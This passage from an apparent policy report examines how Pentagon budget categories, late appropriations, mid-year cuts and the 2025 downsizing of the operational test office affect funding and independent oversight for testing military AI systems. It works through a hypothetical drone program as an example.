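Real software programs have described similar problems. *Measure and Assess the Effectiveness of Navy and DoD Pilot BA-08 (Software)* (Bianco and Hujber, 2024), a Naval Postgraduate School study, reviewed DoD's reports to Congress on software funding. Programs reported difficulty managing a list of planned features when the features needed different categories of money. Some also had trouble buying software licenses, because DoD required procurement money for an initial three-year license and operations money for renewals. A program with enough money in one category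 could still be unable to buy a tool because it lacked the other.

### One line for software

In *Software Is Never Done*, a 2019 study Congress had requested on how DoD develops and buys software, the Defense Innovation Board recommended a new appropriation that would pay for all stages of a software program, instead of separate ones. The board wrote that "colors of money tend to doom programs." It argued that developers keep changing software after release, so it doesn't pass neatly from development to production and maintenance.

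DoD and Congress tried a smaller version of this idea in FY2021, when they started Budget Activity 8, the software pilot line, inside the existing RDT&E accounts. Selected programs may use it to buy and maintain software as well as to develop new versions. Bianco and Hujber write that it can pay for hardware, cloud services, infrastructure, tools and rapid prototyping.

If the hypothetical drone program joined, it could pay for all five kinds of work in the table from this line. The manager wouldn't have to decide whether each retraining was maintenance or development. The program would also have two years to commit money for monitoring and routine retests, instead of the one year that operations money normally allows.

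A manager can't choose to use the line alone, though. The services and senior Pentagon offices nominate programs, and Congress has to approve them. DoD began selecting the first group in September 2019, and those programs started receiving the money between January and March 2021. This would probably be too slow for a team that discovers an urgent need for testing.

The first programs also had to be fully funded already and have a moderate to high chance of success. DoD said that the pilot couldn't be a "get-well opportunity" for programs in financial trouble. It preferred teams already using agile development, in which they build software in short cycles and respond to users as they go. Later criteria favored programs that wanted more than $20 million a year from the line, released software several times a year and had used agile methods for at least a few years.

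The hypothetical drone program might be large enough to qualify in FY2029, when it would receive $30 million, but a new team would have little experience. The program's budget could also fall below $20 million after the main development ended, when it would be making the frequent updates that the pilot is meant to support.

The eight programs Congress approved for FY2021 included a Navy system for planning maritime operations, an Army cyber defense program, a system for background investigations and Project Maven. Maven is the most relevant to AI, but it is a poor test of whether combining funding categories helps. It was the only one of the eight that had previously used RDT&E money alone, so it had no separate categories to combine.

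### How large the pilot line has become

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the budget exhibit that lists DoD's research and development spending, shows how the line has grown.

| Software pilot line, $ million | FY2025 actual | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | 866 | 1,130 | 1,877 |
| Mandatory funding | None shown | 487 | 109 |
| Total | 866 | 1,617 | 1,986 |
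| Army programs, included in the total | 75 | 89 | 94 |

The FY2027 request is 2.3 times the FY2025 amount but only about 0.6 percent of all the RDT&E money DoD requested. Mandatory funding makes the growth look uneven. Without it, the line would grow by about 30 percent in FY2026 and 66 percent in FY2027. The Army would receive less than 5 percent of the FY2027 total.

The total covers more than spending on software programs. In earlier budgets, DoD also used this category for a fund called Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies, which helps companies get new products, many of them hardware, into military use. An increase in the total could come from a fielding fund, a larger budget for an existing software program or a new program joining the pilot. Judging the pilot's growth from the exhibit requires separating these causes. The summary totals also don't show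 how much any program spends on testing.

### What the evaluations found

Two studies from the Naval Postgraduate School looked for benefits from the pilot. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of the use of Colorless Appropriations*, Reed, Shimizu and Shifflett (2022) compared the performance of the Navy's planning system, Maritime Tactical Command and Control, before and after it joined the pilot. They also collected budget data from a Navy cybersecurity program that kept using separate categories.

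The clearest improvement was in paperwork. The planning system's budget team spent 38.6 hours preparing its budget in FY2020, before the change, and 16.2 hours in FY2022. This is a 58 percent reduction, but only about 22 hours, or roughly three working days. The cybersecurity program spent 28.5 hours on its FY2022 budget and expected a single category to reduce this to about 18.

The average time from completing a feature to getting approval for release rose from 279 days for the first software delivery to 334 for the second. The shortest wait, measured from the last feature completed, rose from 153 days to 189. Yet the study's overall effectiveness score increased from 0.52 to 0.85.

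The score rose because the delivery time increased from 5.1 months to 6.3, closer to the researchers' ideal of 7.5 months. They set that ideal after interviewing a retired Navy captain with experience in software acquisition. They scored delivery with a bell curve, exp(−½((x − 7.5)/2.12)²), where x is the delivery time in months, so delivery in three months would have scored only about 0.11. Delivery counted for 99 percent of the overall score and budgeting hours for 1 percent.

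The captain reasoned that going much faster would raise costs without helping users much, since the software would still need about three months of security approval. That may be reasonable for this program, but the higher score doesn't show that the pilot helped the Navy deliver software faster.

The cost result is also weak. The program's budget fell from $14.6 million in FY2020 to $11.0 million in FY2021, then rose to $14.8 million in FY2022. The average was lower after the change only because of the transition year. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that two deliveries were too few to separate the pilot's effects from normal variation. The two deliveries also don't make a clean comparison, because the first received approval in September 2021, months after the pilot money started to arrive.

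The transition also created extra work. The year began under a continuing resolution, and the program's new budget line counted as a new start, so the team had to keep using its old accounts and transfer the costs later. It also had to explain the unfamiliar kind of money to contracting staff. Reed and colleagues found that this work canceled most of the first year's time savings.

Bianco and Hujber looked at more programs but had less control over the evidence, which came from four DoD reports to Congress from October 2021 to February 2023. The reports covered the eight pilot programs and some similar programs with traditional funding. Participants reported that the single funding category made it easier to buy licenses, respond to users and manage their budgets. The Space Force's command and control program delivered eight applications that users accepted for operations in FY2021, up from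 three the year before. The Army cyber defense program reported avoiding $1.1 million in costs.

These results are encouraging, but participants supplied much of the evidence themselves and had an interest in keeping the flexibility. DoD had also chosen programs it expected to succeed. One of the Army's comparison programs used only RDT&E money, so it couldn't show what happens when a program has to manage several categories of money. Most pilot programs were trying other software reforms at the same time. Bianco and Hujber concluded that they couldn't attribute the improvements to the pilot alone.

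### Convenience and control

Even without these evaluations, there is a case for a single category, because it would remove the legal problem in the hypothetical drone program, where three updates added functions and the manager had budgeted for two. With $2 million in a single line, the manager could pay for all four retests. The manager would also have no reason to avoid an independent test just because it changed which account funded the update.

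Some reformers would go further than the pilot line and abolish the categories across DoD. Eric Lofgren, who researched defense acquisition at George Mason University, has argued that a deeper problem is DoD's practice of budgeting for narrowly defined programs years in advance. If he is right, combining the categories solves only part of the problem. The hypothetical drone team would still wait 21 months, because the pilot line lets a program use its money more flexibly but doesn't give it more money.

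Appropriators are concerned that a single budget line gives the program manager more say over how much a program spends on development and how much on running the system. With separate accounts, Congress sets both limits. The Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee said it wouldn't support expanding the pilot until DoD produced better quantitative measures. It also asked DoD to compare each program's actual spending with its plan, activity by activity.

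This concern applies to testing. If the hypothetical program has $0.5 million of operations money for monitoring, the manager generally can't use it to develop a major new function. If a single budget line covered both, a manager under pressure to deliver could cut monitoring to pay for new functions without asking anyone to move money between accounts.

Separate budget categories give testing only limited protection. Development and initial testing both use RDT&E money, so a manager can pay for a development overrun by cutting tests. To protect testing, a program would need a separate budget for it, whether it used one category or three.

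DoD's FY2027 request for the Golden Dome missile defense fund breaks a single account into its parts. Of the $17.5 billion requested, it lists $14.2 billion for RDT&E, $2.1 billion for procurement and $1.1 billion for operations. A software program could list planned testing in a similar way, so that Congress could see if the program later spent the money on something else. A strict limit on moving the money, however, would remove some of the flexibility the pilot was meant to provide.

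### Whether the pilot has increased testing

There is no good evidence that the pilot has led programs to test more. DoD's template for collecting data from participants covered budget problems, delivery times, release frequency, the share of changes that fail and the time needed to restore service. These measures can reveal some consequences of poor testing, but the template didn't cover how many tests a program ran, how much they cost or which ones it skipped.

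More frequent releases don't show whether testing is adequate either. Suppose the hypothetical drone program uses the pilot line to release eight updates a year instead of four but keeps its retesting budget at $2 million. It would have $250,000 for each update, half as much as before. That might be enough if the updates were smaller or the team had automated its tests, but the team might also have stopped testing the model in snow. The Defense Innovation Board recommended automated testing separately from the new funding category, so it evidently didn't expect the category alone to ensure adequate testing.

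The longer wait for approval in the Navy program is equally hard to interpret. Testers may have examined the second delivery more carefully, or the software may have waited longer for an approval meeting, and the published dates don't show which.

The pilot has probably made some testing easier to pay for, because participants no longer need a different category of money for each task. To learn whether they also test more, DoD could ask each program for its test spending per release before and after it joined, and for a list of the tests it planned but didn't run.

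## Keeping tests going through late budgets and mid-year cuts

A program manager with enough test money in the right category still has to wait for Congress to release it, usually until after the fiscal year has begun. From FY2011 through FY2025, DoD averaged about four months a year under continuing resolutions, according to GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026). Even after the full budget arrives, a service may take some of a program's money for other needs.

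### What a continuing resolution allows

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) follows the usual pattern for a stopgap. It lets DoD continue the projects it carried out in FY2026, at the same rate and under the same conditions. DoD can't use the money to produce a new item, raise a production rate, or start or resume a project that had no funding in FY2026. The ban applies even to a subprogram within a program element. Agencies must also take only the most limited funding action needed to continue existing work.

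Whether a first test counts as a new start therefore depends partly on how the service wrote its budget. The hypothetical drone team could probably begin testing under a stopgap if the work belonged to a project that already had money. But if the service had given testing its own new budget line to protect it from development overruns, the test would probably have to wait for the full budget.

Even experienced officials can find this rule confusing. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Impact of Continuing Resolutions on DoD Acquisition Programs* (2025) describes an Army aircraft program that was moving to a new program element in FY2025. Army officials thought this made it a new start and asked for an exemption, but a Pentagon lawyer decided that relabeling an existing program didn't make it new.

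Congress can write exemptions, known as anomalies, into a stopgap. For FY2024, the services asked the comptroller for 87 anomalies for acquisition programs. The comptroller sent 46 to the White House budget office, and Congress approved one in the first stopgap, for a ballistic missile submarine. The comptroller forwarded none of the 27 requests that concerned funding problems. The FY2027 stopgap has exemptions for shipbuilding cost increases and for up to $2.9 billion of national security systems. An $8 million drone test would have little chance of getting an exemption.

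### The late budgets of FY2026 and FY2027

DoD went through two funding lapses and a stopgap before its FY2026 appropriations became law. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service, and the last column shows how the rules apply to a test program.

| Period | Source of money | Likely effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | No new annual appropriations | A test could continue on unexpired money from earlier years |
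| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | Continuing resolution | Existing work could continue, generally at FY2025 levels; new development programs could not start |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | No new annual appropriations | As in the first lapse |
| From February 3, 2026 | Full-year act, Public Law 119-75 | New tests with funding in the act could start |

DoD entered the first lapse with $382.4 billion in unexpired money that it hadn't yet committed, so a program with RDT&E money left from FY2025 could keep testing. Most FY2025 operations money had expired the night before the lapse began, so a team that relied on it to retest a fielded model was more likely to have to stop.

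Congress acted earlier the next year. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reports that congressional leaders agreed in July to start work on a stopgap to avoid another shutdown on October 1. The Senate passed its version 90 to 6 in August, and the House agreed 370 to 48 on September 1. The President signed it the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). By then, Congress had finished none of the 12 annual appropriations bills.

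On December 7, four days before the stopgap was due to expire, negotiators still had not agreed on a replacement. Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, describes a Senate plan to combine funding that would last into early 2027 with several other bills, while House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. The talks also depended on a compromise that would stop funding for offensive action against Iran but pay to rebuild munitions stocks. The Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, put the munitions need at $45 billion, according to Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*.

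Trapnell writes that the White House has reportedly suggested a stopgap through March 31 and that some Democrats want one that ends in February. The March date would keep programs on temporary funding for half of FY2027.

### The drone test under a late budget

If the FY2029 budget is as late as the FY2026 one, the hypothetical drone team's 21-month wait for its $8 million would become 25 months. The money would arrive in February 2029 instead of October 2028, and by then the developers would have updated the model eight times since the team identified the need.

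The test could slip by more than the four months. Suppose the team has booked a range for January 2029 to fly over snow. It can't sign the contract without money, so it loses the booking. Even after Congress acts, the money takes time to reach a program. In FY2018, a Navy surveillance ship program waited seven weeks for its funds after the appropriation, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. With the same lag, the drone team would get its money in late March, when there may be little snow left. It could test over desert that spring but might have to wait until the following winter to test over snow.

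Military commands told GAO that they schedule exercises later in the fiscal year because they expect stopgap funding in the first quarter, and that forces and transport can then be in short supply. Test ranges could be similarly crowded if many programs wait until spring to test.

A program that already has test money can keep working, but more slowly than planned. In a variation on the drone example, suppose the program had $4 million for testing in FY2028 and was due to receive $8 million in FY2029. Four months at the old rate would provide $1.33 million, half of the $2.67 million that an even share of the new budget would have provided. To keep to its plan for the year, the team would have to spend the remaining $6.67 million in eight months, or $0.83 million a month, which is 25 percent faster than originally planned.

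This calculation assumes that the service gives every program an equal share. In practice, the White House budget office releases money to each account, and DoD divides it among programs. A service could give the drone more by giving another program less. But $1.33 million wouldn't pay for the $3 million operational test in one contract, and splitting the work into smaller orders can raise its price.

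A late budget disrupts testing more when the tests are paid for with one-year money. If the program moves into quarterly retesting in FY2030, it needs $2 million that it didn't have the year before. If the budget is four months late, the October and January updates could both come out before the retesting money arrives. The team could still test the January version in February, but testing the October version would be of little use because units would have stopped using it. Any operations money left over would expire in September.

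### How a delay can lead to a cut

Late money can also make a program look as if it doesn't need its full budget. Each spring, the comptroller's office reviews whether programs are committing money as fast as they should. For FY2024, the office told programs in its guidance that they couldn't blame poor performance on continuing resolutions. Its officials told the Inspector General that they do consider how long a continuing resolution lasts, but still have to find money to move elsewhere.

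The Space Force's Space Data Fusion program, which improves access to data from sensors that track objects in space, was due to receive $205 million in FY2024, up from $58 million in FY2023. Until Congress passed the full appropriation in March, the program was funded at the FY2023 rate, 28 percent of the new one. Program officials said the Air Force nevertheless judged its spending against the $205 million, then cut $15 million because it had spent too little.

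A reviewer who ignored the stopgap would also conclude that the hypothetical program with the doubled test budget was slow and had money to spare. After four months, it could have committed at most $1.33 million of its $8 million, or 17 percent, compared with 33 percent at an even pace.

The Navy ship program's problems lasted longer. After its late start in FY2018, the Navy cut that year's funding from $12 million to $7 million, and the program missed the comptroller's spending targets every year until FY2023. By March 2023 it was almost two years behind schedule. Much of this account comes from program officials, who had reason to blame the budget. Still, the sequence is plausible, and it could easily happen to a test program that waits for both money and a finished model.

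### Moving money during the year

A manager who loses test money, or discovers a new need, can ask for a reprogramming. The approval required depends on the source and amount of the money. Moving funds between tasks within one budget line generally needs only approval within the program or the service. Moving them between lines in the same account counts as a reprogramming, and DoD can approve smaller ones itself.

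Larger moves of money need agreement from the comptroller and the White House budget office, then prior approval from the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees. DoD measures each change against a document that records the starting amount for every line. In FY2020, an increase to an RDT&E line needed the committees' approval if it exceeded $10 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever was less. Congress can revise the thresholds each year, so a manager has to check the current ones.

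Under the FY2020 rule, the service could fund a retest for the hypothetical drone program without going to Congress. If the program's $30 million budget for FY2029 were a single line, the service could add up to $6 million from elsewhere in the account. That would cover a $0.5 million retest but not the full $8 million for initial testing. The service would also have to find another program to take the money from.

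Moving money from one account to another is a transfer, which needs specific authority in law even for small amounts. The drone team would need a transfer if it had operations money for a retest that turned out to require RDT&E money. The main authority, section 8005 of the annual defense appropriations act, is for higher-priority needs that arise from unforeseen military requirements. The team would have a stronger case for using it if the retest were needed because an opponent had introduced new camouflage than if someone had forgotten to budget for the test.

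DoD uses these powers for research and testing accounts. OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide*, a copy of the White House budget office's spending approvals for one FY2026 account, shows a $100 million transfer into the account under section 8005, about 0.3 percent of the account's $35 billion appropriation. Smaller transfers moved money in and out. The entries don't include the purpose of the transfers, so it is unclear whether testing gained or lost money.

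### One-time mandatory money

Mandatory funding can avoid some of these delays, because a continuing resolution restricts only the money it provides. A program with funds from the 2025 reconciliation law, Public Law 119-21, can start a new test in October even if Congress has not passed the annual appropriations bills.

It is difficult to tell how much of the law's money pays for AI testing. The law provides $124 million to improve the AI capabilities of DoD's Test Resource Management Center, which could mean tools for testing AI or AI that helps test other weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) points out that elsewhere in the law, Congress often provided money for broad purposes and didn't publish the usual explanation tying each provision to a budget line. Money for developing autonomous drones, for example, may cover tests whose cost isn't listed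 separately.

DoD's $350 billion request for FY2027 has a similar problem. Besides the AI infrastructure, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and $500 million for high-priority AI projects. None of these has a separate amount for testing. A $4.5 billion item for drones that work together mentions test activities alongside software and control systems but gives no breakdown. In September, Smith reported that many people doubted the reconciliation bill could pass.

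Hurst, then acting comptroller, said DoD had requested mandatory funding partly to pay for "one-time" increases and partly to have more freedom over when to commit the money. Such funding could suit the hypothetical drone's $8 million of initial testing, which has a definite end. It is poorly suited to the $2 million a year of retesting, because the need for retesting continues after the money runs out.

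DoD can commit the money from Public Law 119-21, the reconciliation law, only through FY2029. A program that relies on it should therefore have replacement funding in the FY2030 budget, which means getting it into the service's proposal by July 2028. If that budget is also late, the program may face another gap. The FY2027 stopgap bases its funding rate on the regular FY2026 appropriations acts, which don't include the reconciliation law. If an FY2030 stopgap used the same wording, a test effort funded entirely with mandatory money might have no previous rate to continue.

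Some programs may find another sponsor. General Mike Guetlein, who heads the Golden Dome missile defense program, said the Space Force could decide to continue certain investments if Golden Dome no longer could, according to Defense Daily. The Space Force would then have to fund that work alongside its own priorities.

### The war with Iran and operations money

Operations accounts were under unusually high pressure in 2026. The United States began its military operation against Iran on February 28, 25 days after DoD received its full FY2026 appropriations. Hurst told Congress in May that the operation had cost $29 billion so far, which DoD acknowledged was incomplete. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organization, later estimated the additional cost at $34 billion to $42 billion. The head of the Navy said the service was already cutting exercises, flight hours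 and instruction for recruits.

In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026), Adam Lackey argues that this squeeze also threatens AI. Military commands generally buy AI planning software with operations money, so it competes with training and maintenance. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software to the military, and the article acknowledges this commercial interest.

On June 24, the White House asked Congress for an $87.6 billion supplemental appropriation, extra money outside the regular budget. Of that, $67.1 billion was for defense, including $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion for munitions. Lackey objects that the request had no dedicated money for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what it would buy.

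The budget categories support Lackey's basic argument. A commander who is canceling flights to save operations money will find it hard to justify a new software license. But Lackey doesn't identify a command that canceled an AI purchase because of the war. A dedicated budget line for buying software would benefit companies like Onebrief, but it might not pay for any tests.

Retesting could be more vulnerable to cuts than the software itself, because users would notice a canceled license immediately but might not notice a missed retest until the model failed. If the hypothetical drone program paid for its $2 million of annual retesting with operations money, a service short of fuel money could postpone a test and leave the model running.

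### Evidence of delayed AI tests

No audit or news report found so far identifies an AI test that was delayed by a stopgap budget, shutdown or mid-year cut. The closest documented case is a Pacific exercise meant to validate land-based strikes using an experimental radar. *DOD feeling the bite as government shutdown becomes second longest* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that DoD told Congress during the 2025 shutdown that it had canceled significant parts of the exercise. This shows that a funding lapse can stop parts of a test-like event, but the article doesn't mention AI.

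Evidence about weapons programs in general is mixed. In the GAO survey, 36 of 74 acquisition programs reported that continuing resolutions had affected their schedules in FY2022 through FY2024, for example by delaying contracts or deliveries. Another 33 reported little or no effect of any kind. The programs weren't a representative sample, so these shares don't apply to DoD as a whole.

The harm predicted from continuing resolutions doesn't always occur. Acquisition Talk's *The great debate on how continuing resolutions affect DoD* (2021) quotes a GAO official's summary of 254 program reports from FY2017 through FY2019. Seven warned of risks from continuing resolutions, but none of the predicted effects occurred. The same official noted that the Navy had committed 19 percent of its RDT&E money in the first quarter of FY2018, under a continuing resolution, and 46 percent in the first quarter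 of FY2019, without one.

GAO's later figures, which cover more years, show how much RDT&E money DoD committed in each quarter of the first year it was available. They suggest that long stopgaps mostly shift spending within the year.

| Length of stopgap funding, FY2013–FY2023 | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months or less | 12% | 29% | 23% | 20% | 84% |
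| More than three months | 13% | 18% | 23% | 27% | 81% |

By the end of the year, the difference was only three percentage points. Moving some work from winter to summer may do little harm to a ship that takes a decade to build, but a team testing an AI model that changes every quarter could miss one or two versions during that delay.

Managers also plan around late budgets, which makes the effects harder to see. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2021) found that the services may postpone contracts and nonessential training early in the year. Program officials told the Inspector General that they schedule contracts for the second or third quarter, when they are more likely to have full funding. DoD didn't track the actual effects of continuing resolutions on its programs. The Inspector General recommended that it start, but the comptroller hadn't responded when the audit came out in July 2025. Even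 better tracking could miss some of the lost time, because a team that schedules a test for April, expecting no money before February, can later report that it tested on time.

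## Securing independent operational testing

Even a program that gets its test money on time and in the right category may have nobody independent to judge the results. The program manager controls much of the test budget and needs the system to pass, and the service that runs the operational test usually wants the system too. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 as an outside check. In 2025 the Secretary of Defense cut its staff by more than half, and DoD's FY2027 request would cut its budget by two-thirds.

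### What DOT&E can require

The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun failed in tests, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986.

*Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense* (Department of Defense, 2024), the FY2025 budget justification for DOT&E, describes the office's powers. DOT&E approves a program's overall test strategy and the detailed plans for its operational tests. Its staff oversee how the services prepare and run the tests, then analyze the data and judge whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable. The director reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and each year summarizes all operational testing and says whether DoD has enough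 test resources.

A major program can't go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until its operational testing is complete. But a program can complete the tests and still do poorly in them. DOT&E found in 2000 that the V-22 Osprey was not operationally suitable, mainly because of problems such as poor reliability and difficult maintenance. *Warren to Hegseth* (2025), a press release from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, notes that the Pentagon kept flying it.

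Much of the office's influence therefore depends on who reads its reports. William LaPlante, who ran DoD acquisition in the Biden administration, called DOT&E "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly, because it will tell Congress if they don't (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025).

The production rule gives DOT&E little leverage over AI software, which has no production stage. The office's approval of test strategies matters more for AI, but only programs on its oversight list need that approval.

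DOT&E doesn't pay for most operational tests. The hypothetical drone program would pay the $3 million for its own operational testing, which the service's test agency would run. DOT&E's budget pays for outside analysts, travel to tests, cyber assessments and technical support. If Congress cut that budget, the drone program would still have its $3 million, but nobody outside the service might have time to notice if the test was too easy.

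### How a program reaches the oversight list

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog, reports in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025) that programs above certain cost thresholds must be on the list and that the director or the Secretary can designate others. The list also includes programs from the faster acquisition routes, which the law doesn't name explicitly.

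With a $30 million budget in FY2029, the hypothetical drone program would probably fall below the thresholds. The director could still add it to the list, perhaps because it was the first program to use a new kind of model. It might also receive oversight as part of a larger program, such as a new aircraft that carries the model. Otherwise, DOT&E wouldn't review its test strategy and would probably never report on it to Congress.

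The list also affects who checks a program against DoD's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI, which has rules on independent test data, attacks on the model and expert staff. If a DOT&E reviewer finds that a listed program's test images came from the same flights as its training images, the reviewer can withhold approval of the test plan, but on an unlisted program the service has to catch the problem itself.

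Because the manual leaves out generative AI, a reviewer has less guidance for a system that writes intelligence summaries than for one that recognizes trucks. The rules may also change soon. DOT&E said in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it would overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals with its partners.

An AI system outside the list may still get some independent scrutiny through DOT&E's cyber assessments, which take place during military exercises. DOT&E planned about 60 of these events for FY2024 and 70 for FY2025. Its 2024 plans included assessing AI as military commands began to use it, to see whether the technology was secure, whether it helped the mission and whether it gave attackers new ways in. However, these assessments happen after fielding, and an exercise built around a cyberattack may not show whether a model can detect trucks in snow.

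### The May 2025 reorganization

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate any function that was redundant or not required by law. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilian positions, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. The remaining civilian staff were to receive layoff notices within seven days. Contractor support had to end in the same week, and DOT&E could ask for some of it back only after 60 days, subject to the Deputy Secretary's review. Hegseth also put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge of the office.

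Accounts of the cut give different starting numbers because they count different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a staff of 94, with 82 civilians and 12 military members. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. The positions listed by unit in a table in GAO's June 2026 audit add up to 89.

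| What the figure counts | Before the memo | After the memo | Initial cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions, filled or vacant | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian positions in GAO's table | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 | 66% |
| Civilian and military staff | 94 | 46 | 51% |

In the reorganization, DOT&E abolished a directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. GAO's table has no separate row for it, which may account for part of the gap between 89 and 126. The difference between the 82 civilians in one account and the 106 filled positions in another is harder to explain. None of these figures includes contractors, who numbered between 100 and 200, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

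The office has recovered some of its staff, but unevenly. By January 2026, the cyber assessment program had 9 positions, compared with 10 before the memo, and the space and strategic warfare group had 9 of its former 14. The land warfare group had 5 of 19, and the air group had 6 of 14. The land or air group would probably handle a surveillance drone.

Abolishing the directorate may matter more for AI than the totals do. Other staff may have taken over its work on emerging technologies, but GAO's table shows no unit with that name or with AI in its title.

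### What GAO's audit found

In its report on the FY2026 defense authorization bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review the reorganization. From January to June 2026, the auditors compared DOT&E's structure and staffing before and after the memo. They interviewed officials from DOT&E, the Deputy Secretary's office and the Pentagon's personnel service, and reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the nonprofit research center that supplied much of DOT&E's analysis.

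GAO concluded that the office had less capacity to oversee testing. Much of the evidence came from the office's action officers, who assess individual programs. They said they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that they identified electronic warfare as one of the gaps.

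These officers had lost colleagues and had reason to object to the cuts, but they were also best placed to know which test plans they no longer had time to read. A rough calculation supports them. Before the cuts, DOT&E had about 3.0 programs on its list for each civilian position in GAO's table. It had 5.8 in June 2025, using the shorter list that followed, and 3.8 in January 2026. Each position therefore covered more programs than before, even after the office removed about a third of its programs and regained 15 positions. The calculation includes administrative staff and treats every program as equal, so it measures workload only approximately.

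Ending the contracts also cut off action officers' access to DOT&E's raw test data, which IDA managed, for about two months. For an AI program, such a gap could leave a reviewer without the records needed to compare a new model with an earlier one. The office lost some of its secure workspace too, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

DOT&E lost senior leaders as well as other staff. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, with roughly the standing of two-star generals when they dealt with the services. Those jobs are now done by less senior action officers in addition to their own, who may find it harder to tell a general that a test is inadequate. The director told GAO he was trying to turn these roles into senior supervisory posts.

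GAO says the reorganization streamlined some of the office's processes. But it also found that the change increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", meaning faults that no tester had recorded.

GAO found a risk but did not identify a fielded system that had failed because of the cuts. Its audit was unlikely to reveal one because it examined the office rather than the performance of individual weapons. The audit also ended only 13 months after the memo, and many programs take longer than that to move from a test plan to real use. An AI model can move much faster, so its failures might appear sooner, but GAO's findings concern weapon programs in general and are not specific to AI.

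### A shorter list and a faster route

From FY2021 to FY2024, DOT&E's oversight list had between 237 and 266 programs. It then fell 35 percent, from 265 in FY2024 to 173 in FY2025. Some of the removed programs had finished testing, and others had been canceled or merged. DOT&E decided that the rest no longer needed its oversight. Completions, cancellations, and mergers might have shortened the list even with a full staff. Defense News doesn't report how many programs left for each reason, so it is unclear how much of the drop represents lost oversight.

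Other published counts of the programs on the list are from different dates. DoD told Senator Elizabeth Warren on August 5, 2025, that the list had 251 programs. Two days later, DOT&E posted a version without 94 of them, according to an October letter from her office. The new version was dated July 31, before DoD replied to Warren. The removed programs included the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, a large program still in development.

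DOT&E's coverage is less extensive in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototyping and fielding that skips many steps required of major programs. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. Congress had given it $10.6 million in FY2024 to widen this coverage, and DOT&E's March 2024 budget justification described its oversight of "all" middle-tier programs as a congressional mandate.

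The effect of the $10.6 million is hard to judge without knowing how many middle-tier efforts DOT&E covered in 2023. Spread over 110 efforts, the money would have come to about $96,000 each. That might pay someone to review a test strategy, attend a trial and check the analysis, but it wouldn't pay for the trial itself. Some of the 110 may be early prototypes with little to test.

Action officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire testing requirements. GAO's summary gives no case in which a service did so, but program managers do have an incentive to avoid oversight. If the hypothetical drone program used the middle tier, its manager could ask DOT&E to add it to the list. Few managers with a deadline would do so, because an overworked office would then have to approve the test strategy before operational testing could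 begin.

### The budget, line by line

DOT&E has its own account, divided into three lines, within DoD's research and testing funding. The figures below come from the Department of War's FY2027 research budget exhibit.

| Line, $ million | FY2025 actual | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation (the main line) | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire test and evaluation | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
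| Operational test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | None |
| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

The FY2027 request would cut the total by 67 percent in one year. Live-fire testing would lose 90 percent of its money, and the main line, which pays for reviews of test plans and for the cyber assessments, would lose 33 percent. In its FY2025 budget, before the reorganization, DoD had expected to need $137.8 million for the main line in FY2027. The request for that line is $36.4 million lower, a difference of about a quarter.

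The third line may matter most for AI. In the FY2025 budget, DoD moved $43.4 million into it from the main line, partly to continue work on faster ways of testing new technologies, including AI and autonomous systems, hypersonic weapons, directed energy and space systems. DoD didn't say how much was for AI. The FY2027 request includes no money for the line.

The budget exhibit contains only tables and does not explain the cuts. The closest official explanation is Hegseth's memo, in which he ended contractor support and promised savings of more than $300 million a year. For the previous year, *Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, from the commercial budget database HigherGov, ties reductions in that budget line to an executive order on advisory contracts. This is consistent with the memo, because DOT&E spent much of its money on outside analysts.

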